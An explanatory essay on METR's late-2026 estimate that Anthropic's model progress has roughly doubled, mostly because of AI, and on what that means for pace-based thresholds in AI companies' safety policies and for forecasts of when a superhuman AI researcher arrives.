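In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters gave median dates for the automated coder ranging from November 2027 to January 2030. METR's estimate is also relevant to a different kind of milestone, used in AI companies' safety policies, that depends on how fast AI is improving rather than on what any one system can do.

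### Thresholds based on pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. In March 2025, it had two thresholds for AI research, one based on an AI's skill and the other on the pace of progress. An AI would reach the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the second if it caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

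In February 2026, Anthropic described the pace threshold as AI fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive, which is much easier to achieve. Anthropic (2026) revised the text in April to specify capabilities.

According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions:

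- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to go twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The cause is plausibly AI automating research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

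Because the threshold depends on what Anthropic "expects," the company can cross it and act before progress has doubled for long enough to measure. But outsiders can't check an expectation about models they haven't seen.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which plays a similar role, combined the two kinds of test in its April 2025 version. Its highest threshold for AI self-improvement is met if an AI outperforms human research scientists, or if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI called the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. A fivefold speedup is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling, and a company that waited for several months of it before acting would already be far into a takeoff.

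### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study is the best public evidence on whether progress has doubled. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The team saw performance data for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

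The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, and it offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later speedup look bigger than it was, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" takes these uncertainties into account, and it said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

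METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

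Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described the purpose as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing, which makes the 80% figure the hardest for outsiders to check. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

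The finding still has some value despite the redactions, because METR could have reported that the redacted evidence contradicted the conclusion, but said that the evidence supported it. The public evidence alone, a benchmark index with a range from 1.1 to 2.9, would justify much less confidence.

### How a doubling becomes 1.7

Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much of the speedup came from AI, because that is what their model predicts. They concluded that METR's report implied an AI-attributed acceleration of 1.7. One can get this figure from METR's two main numbers. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra progress is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without the other causes, progress would be going

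$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times as fast as before.

Here is how the answer changes with the overall pace and AI's share of the acceleration:

| Overall pace | AI causes 50% of the acceleration | AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The calculation mixes two periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% applies to the acceleration at the time of the study. If the pace rose during the year, the current figure would be higher than 1.7.

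Kokotajlo's version of the August model had put the chance of this below 4%, and others were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz wasn't surprised. He argued that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was this fast, and that anyone who changed their views a lot should ask why they hadn't believed those insiders.

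### Why 1.7 takes far more than 1.7 times the labour

Suppose overall progress rises with labour to the power 0.3, because it also depends on compute. Then a labour uplift of 1.7 makes progress only $1.7^{0.3}$, or 1.17, times as fast. To get an acceleration of 1.7, the company needs

$$1.7^{1/0.3} \approx 5.9$$

times the labour.

Greenblatt's private estimate in August was a labour uplift of 1.7. His figures for how labour affects progress convert that to an overall acceleration of about 1.2, in the middle of the range he expected. Anthropic's clarification in April mattered because, by the same formula, doubling researchers' productivity would make progress 1.23 times as fast, while doubling the speed of progress would take about ten times the labour.

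Cotra also arrived at roughly ten, for a full doubling of progress due to AI. If software normally provides between half and two thirds of progress, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. She widened this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra assumed that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding better software. She therefore squared the software speedup to estimate the uplift in labour, which gave 4 to 9 times. She raised this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, companies made up for the loss of easy ideas by hiring and adding chips. They are still hiring at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at its new pace.

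She means that researchers work ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many of them. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, which she found surprisingly close to her estimate.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters disagree so much about the conversion. In April, Anthropic estimated that AI would double overall progress only if it raised productivity by about ten times as much as the company then observed. Greenblatt took this to mean an uplift of about 40 and wrote for Redwood Research that he was very sceptical, since he thought 40 would do much more than double progress. The table compares three conversions, treating Anthropic's as a simple power law:

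| Conversion | Labour uplift needed for a pace of 1.7 | Pace with a labour uplift of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Labour to the power 0.3 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's in April | 17 | 1.6 |

A reported uplift of 12 is therefore compatible with almost any pace in METR's range.

### Was it really AI, and was it really an acceleration?

The most common alternative explanation is that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Scores rose sharply in early 2026, when Anthropic built Mythos, a new tier of model above its Opus models. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump. The internal models in METR's graph rule out that simple version because they continue along the steeper line. Including the newest of them raised the estimate to about 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

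A jump together with a smaller acceleration remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that it fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if Mythos took ten weeks to affect research. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. If that is right, AI contributed less for most of the year than Lifland and colleagues assumed, but progress has still sped up a lot and is speeding up further.

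Hiring could also have contributed. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, two mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. A third preferred an explanation that doesn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic was already growing before October 2025, so hiring could explain an acceleration by itself only if the company had started hiring faster or hiring much better people.

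The baseline is another weakness in the estimate. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it notes that its estimate could be too high if progress in that period was unusually slow. Anthropic's threshold instead uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If progress in some earlier period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the speedup relative to that period is only about 1.6. Cotra nevertheless concluded from the report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

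Finally, AECI covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely it tracks abilities in real work. The newest models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. dprkay adds that developers write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and train models in response to benchmarks, which could make scores follow straight lines regardless of the underlying progress. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 1.9, but weaker reasons to doubt that progress sped up, since METR relied mostly on other evidence.

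### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

Before METR's report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and he expected it sooner than his co-authors did. Five days after the report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed AI down much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They cited the METR report as their biggest reason.

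They compared several methods of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with an AI-attributed acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Trend in how much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
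| Trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The simple trends don't allow for AI speeding up its own progress any further, so their dates may be too late. The date from the last trend could also be too early, because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model gives about a year to reach superintelligence if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, and the superhuman AI researcher has to come before then.

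To get the first row, the forecasters ran the August model many times with different assumptions, kept only the runs that matched METR's finding, and looked at when the superhuman AI researcher arrived in those runs. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which explains the early date. When they also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. The extra progress due to AI then has to grow from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling in a little over three months. That is fast, but slower than in most runs that match the November figure alone.

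Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model's structure is right and its inputs were wrong. But the model assigned such a low probability to what happened that its structure may be wrong, which filtering can't correct.

The range from February 2027 to mid-2028 is also narrower than the real uncertainty, because most of the methods use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports about its staff and tasks. If progress at Anthropic sped up by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.9, several of these dates would all be later.

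Lifland and colleagues looked for the error by trying different inputs and versions of the model, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their top candidates concerns coding by AI that is almost an automated coder. A rough calculation suggests that coding can't be the whole explanation. In their model, AI at the automated coder milestone has about the same effect as making the coding staff 5.7 times as fast. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, that gives a labour uplift of 2.4 and an overall acceleration of only 1.3 to 1.4. To reach an acceleration of 1.7 through coding alone, AI would have to make coding at least 14 times as fast.

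So either coding contributes more to research than these formulas assume, or AI also helps a lot with other parts, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The second possibility fits the filtered runs, in which AI's research taste is better than the forecasters had thought. A milestone that covers only coding would not measure that help.

### Behind AI 2027 on ability and ahead of it on acceleration

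The AI 2027 scenario contains dated predictions, which give another way to check the forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each quantitative prediction for 2025 by how fast progress had been compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means progress was exactly on pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%. They averaged within categories of prediction first, because they considered the mean of all predictions weighted equally, 75%, a worse guide. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. In July, as more data came in, they raised their overall figure to about 75%.

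Progress since April 2025 ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, which put it almost four months behind schedule by July 2026. But Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that the speedup in AI research due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario reaches that speedup in the first half of 2027, close to when its superhuman coder arrives. Anthropic seems to have gained a similar speedup from AI that still needed human researchers for the most important work.

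If both comparisons are right, AI of a given ability speeds up research more than it does in the scenario. The comparisons may also differ because the grading covers many predictions about the whole field, while METR studied a single company. Using METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers could remove much of the five-month lead.

### Which signs came first?

When METR finished its study, nobody had declared that the automated coder milestone had been reached. Kokotajlo's August forecast had an 80% interval for it starting in January 2027, so even he gave it no more than about a 10% chance of arriving in 2026. The milestone would have come too late to serve as a sign that AI was about to speed up research.

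It is less clear that the acceleration came before the milestone itself. METR found that AI can't yet do the most important parts of model training on its own, which suggests the acceleration came first, but an AI only has to do the coding to count as an automated coder. As the toy example showed, a company's actual output hardly changes when its AIs match its human coders, so Anthropic could have passed that point without noticing.

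Staff's reports of how much AI helped them gave an earlier sign of the acceleration. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff survey found an average uplift of 4x, and Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if the figure were real. By his conversion, 4 times the labour makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to what Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report seven months later. The match may be partly luck, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the survey provided a rough estimate before METR's more careful one, which came after much of the acceleration had happened. Kokotajlo and colleagues also reported in April that AI coding agents had improved faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months.

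A change of pace takes time to detect because its effect starts small. METR's trend since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have risen by about 15. Three months after such a change, a new model would score only three or four points above the old trend. A company might have released only one or two models by then, and either could be above the trend just because it is larger than usual.

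Combined revenue can also grow faster just because the mix of companies changes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year so far in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases.

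Anthropic's own assessments changed slowly over the year. In February, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and said that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey of a small number of staff, and it didn't account for the possibility that research might speed up substantially at an earlier stage of automation.

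In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and that Anthropic thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

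The episode shows a weakness of any threshold set at a round number. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty, but it allowed Anthropic to say it hadn't reached the threshold. A policy that required more precautions at 1.5, and more again at 2, would depend less on such a small difference in a disputed estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not say publicly that it had met the threshold until almost four months after mid-July. In AI 2027, the median gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher is four months. In a takeoff that fast, AI could replace a company's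 researchers before the public learned that the pace of progress had doubled.
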